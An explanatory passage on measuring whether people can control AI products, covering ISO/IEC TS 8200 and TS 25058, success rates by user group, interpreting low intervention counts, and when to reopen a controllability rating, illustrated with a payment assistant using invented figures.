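But a test tool can send all these instructions, so a product can do well on all four checks without any users taking part. For example, a cancel button that works in half a second doesn't help a user who checks the account only once a day. The same guidance recommends a diverse group of users for measuring learnability, and evaluators would benefit from applying that advice to user controllability too. ISO/IEC sets no thresholds in TS 25058 because they depend on the system, and it lists the document as due for revision.

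*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review in the journal *Electronics*, explains why the measures lag behind the definitions. ISO/IEC 25059 builds on the 2011 edition of the general quality model, although a new edition came out in 2023. TS 25058 relies on a 2016 standard for its formulas, published before user controllability became a standard property. The review proposes its own metrics for the properties that are new to AI systems, but leaves testing them on real products to future work. Until someone tests them, such metrics are better suited to comparing two versions of a product than to showing that people can avoid harm.

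ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides controllability checks into verification and validation. In general, verification means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it does what people need in actual use. A stop button that works within the specified two seconds passes verification but fails validation if users need it to work within one. TS 8200 covers functional tests, which check whether the control works, and non-functional tests, which in software testing usually check qualities such as speed and reliability.

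Under the specification, control is effective only if the controller can use it for a particular purpose with acceptable side effects, the controller acts through the right set of control points, and the control works as intended. The first condition is easy to leave out of a test plan. For example, a tester who checks only that an agent has stopped won't notice that it left a database partly moved.

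TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation, which in quality engineering usually means judging something already in use from its records. For a control that people rarely need, those records may contain few real emergencies, so they can't replace a test with a planned event. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), a specification in its final draft that year, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

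### A short set of measurements

A team can cover most of what matters with four measurements:

1. The share of remaining hazards that have a working control, or another way for people to avoid the harm.
2. The success rate, meaning the share of people who avoid the harm in a surprise test.
3. The time to effect, from the first sign of the hazard until the person's action takes effect, compared with the time budget.
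4. The success rate and time for each group of people at risk.

The first measurement counts only controls that worked in a test with the fault present. The team should count a hazard as covered without a control if people had enough warning and room to avoid the harm themselves, as a pedestrian does by stepping back.

Suppose the payment assistant has ten hazards that the design can't remove, and the team finds a working control for eight. It then runs the wrong-payment test with 60 people. (All the numbers are invented.)

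| Group | Canceled in time | Success rate | Share supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bank online daily | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 89% |
| People who rarely bank online | 15 of 20 | 75% | 54% |
| Everyone | 54 of 60 | 90% | 81% |

The overall rate of 90 percent doesn't show that one in four occasional users lost the money. As with attentive and disengaged drivers, it also depends on the mix of users. With 50 daily users and 10 occasional ones, the same product would have a rate of about 94 percent.

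The median time to effect might be 4 minutes, well under the 30-minute limit, even though six people took longer than 30 minutes or never canceled. The team should therefore report the slowest tenth as well as the median. It should also list the hazards that have no control alongside the first measurement, because having controls for eight out of ten hazards is a poor result if one of the other two can empty the account.

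### When few people intervene

After release, a team can count how often people use a control, but a low number is ambiguous. People may rarely need the control, may not know about it, may have learned that it doesn't work, or may not notice the hazard.

Suppose two payment assistants each make 100,000 payments, and users of each cancel 18 wrong ones. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
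|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 20 | 360 |
| Canceled in time | 18 | 18 |
| Share canceled | 90% | 5% |
| Wrong payments that went through | 2 | 342 |

The two products' cancellation logs look identical, so the company can't tell the products apart without knowing how many payments were wrong. It can't learn that from cancellations.

Drivers' behavior in a simulator was also hard to interpret. In *Under pressure*, a study of faults in an automated car, only six drivers took control after the turn signals failed without any message, and 32 went back to a word search. Nine took control after a more obvious failure, and none did in the drive without a fault. From the number of takeovers alone, an analyst might have concluded that the car with broken turn signals was nearly as safe as the working one.

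Four kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations.

Logs are most useful when they record attempts as well as successes. A user who presses "cancel" three times, or opens the settings and leaves without changing anything, has probably found a control that doesn't work or that they don't understand. The team should also check a random sample of ordinary cases for errors that nobody reported. If it compares 1,000 payments with their invoices and finds four wrong, it can estimate about 400 wrong in 100,000, which makes the product look much more like B than A.

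In a prompted trial, the company asks some users to find and use the control when nothing is wrong, as in a fire drill. If most of them can't find it, they won't find it in an emergency. The trial doesn't show whether people would notice a real hazard, because the company tells them when to act. To test that, the company can insert a harmless false event, as airports do when they add fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags. The company should get users' agreement in advance, and it must be able to withdraw the event before anyone acts on it harmfully.

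Complaints come from people who noticed a problem, often after failing to solve it themselves, so they are good evidence of a control that people know about but can't use. They provide little evidence about hazards that people never notice, and most people who are harmed don't complain, just as most patients don't appeal a denial. Incident reports cover harm that people did not avoid. A company should also accept these reports from affected people who have no account, such as the supplier who never received the money.

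| Explanation for few interventions | Random sample | Prompted trial | Complaints and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Few errors | Most people can use the control | Few |
| People don't know about the control | Many errors | Most people can't find it | Users ask how they could have stopped it |
| The control doesn't work | Many errors | People find it, but it fails or acts too late | Users report that they tried |
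| People don't notice the hazard | Many errors | Most people can use the control | Late reports, after the harm |

Real products will often fit more than one row. A high number of interventions is ambiguous too, since people also stop a system when they change their minds. A company can ask one optional question about why the person intervened, but only after the control has taken effect.

### When to reopen the rating

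A controllability rating can become wrong after release without anyone making a mistake. ACEA's code covers development only up to the start of production. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) goes further and includes a clause on observing vehicles in operation and resolving problems that come up.

A team should reopen the rating if any of the following happens:

- An update changes the model, the speed at which the system acts, or the tools it can use.
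- New groups start using the product, or it enters places with different bystanders.
- Someone redesigns a warning, a control or a confirmation prompt.
- Logs contain stop commands that failed or took effect too late.
- An attentive person with a working control still could not avoid the harm.
- Interventions fall, but the number of errors in random samples does not.

Model updates need particular attention because they can arrive every few weeks and leave the interface unchanged. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more convincing, so people take longer to notice them. A lower error rate therefore doesn't prove that controllability has stayed the same.

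Even a few incidents can be evidence against a controllability rating. If 90 percent of people can avoid a harm, the chance that four or more of the first ten people fail to avoid it is about 1.3 percent. This calculation applies only if the ten cases are all the hazardous events so far or a random sample of them. People report harm more often than near misses, so ten incident reports will usually include more failures than ten randomly chosen events. A cluster of failures is still a good reason to run a new test.

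After a change, the team can use the time chain to find the hazards for which a step has become slower or the time budget shorter, and retest only those. Suppose an update makes the payment assistant pay all invoices at two in the morning. The cancel button works as before, but the bank's 30-minute cancellation window now passes while most users are asleep. Until the company has new evidence that people can cancel in time, it should assume that they can't and have the assistant hold the payments until morning.
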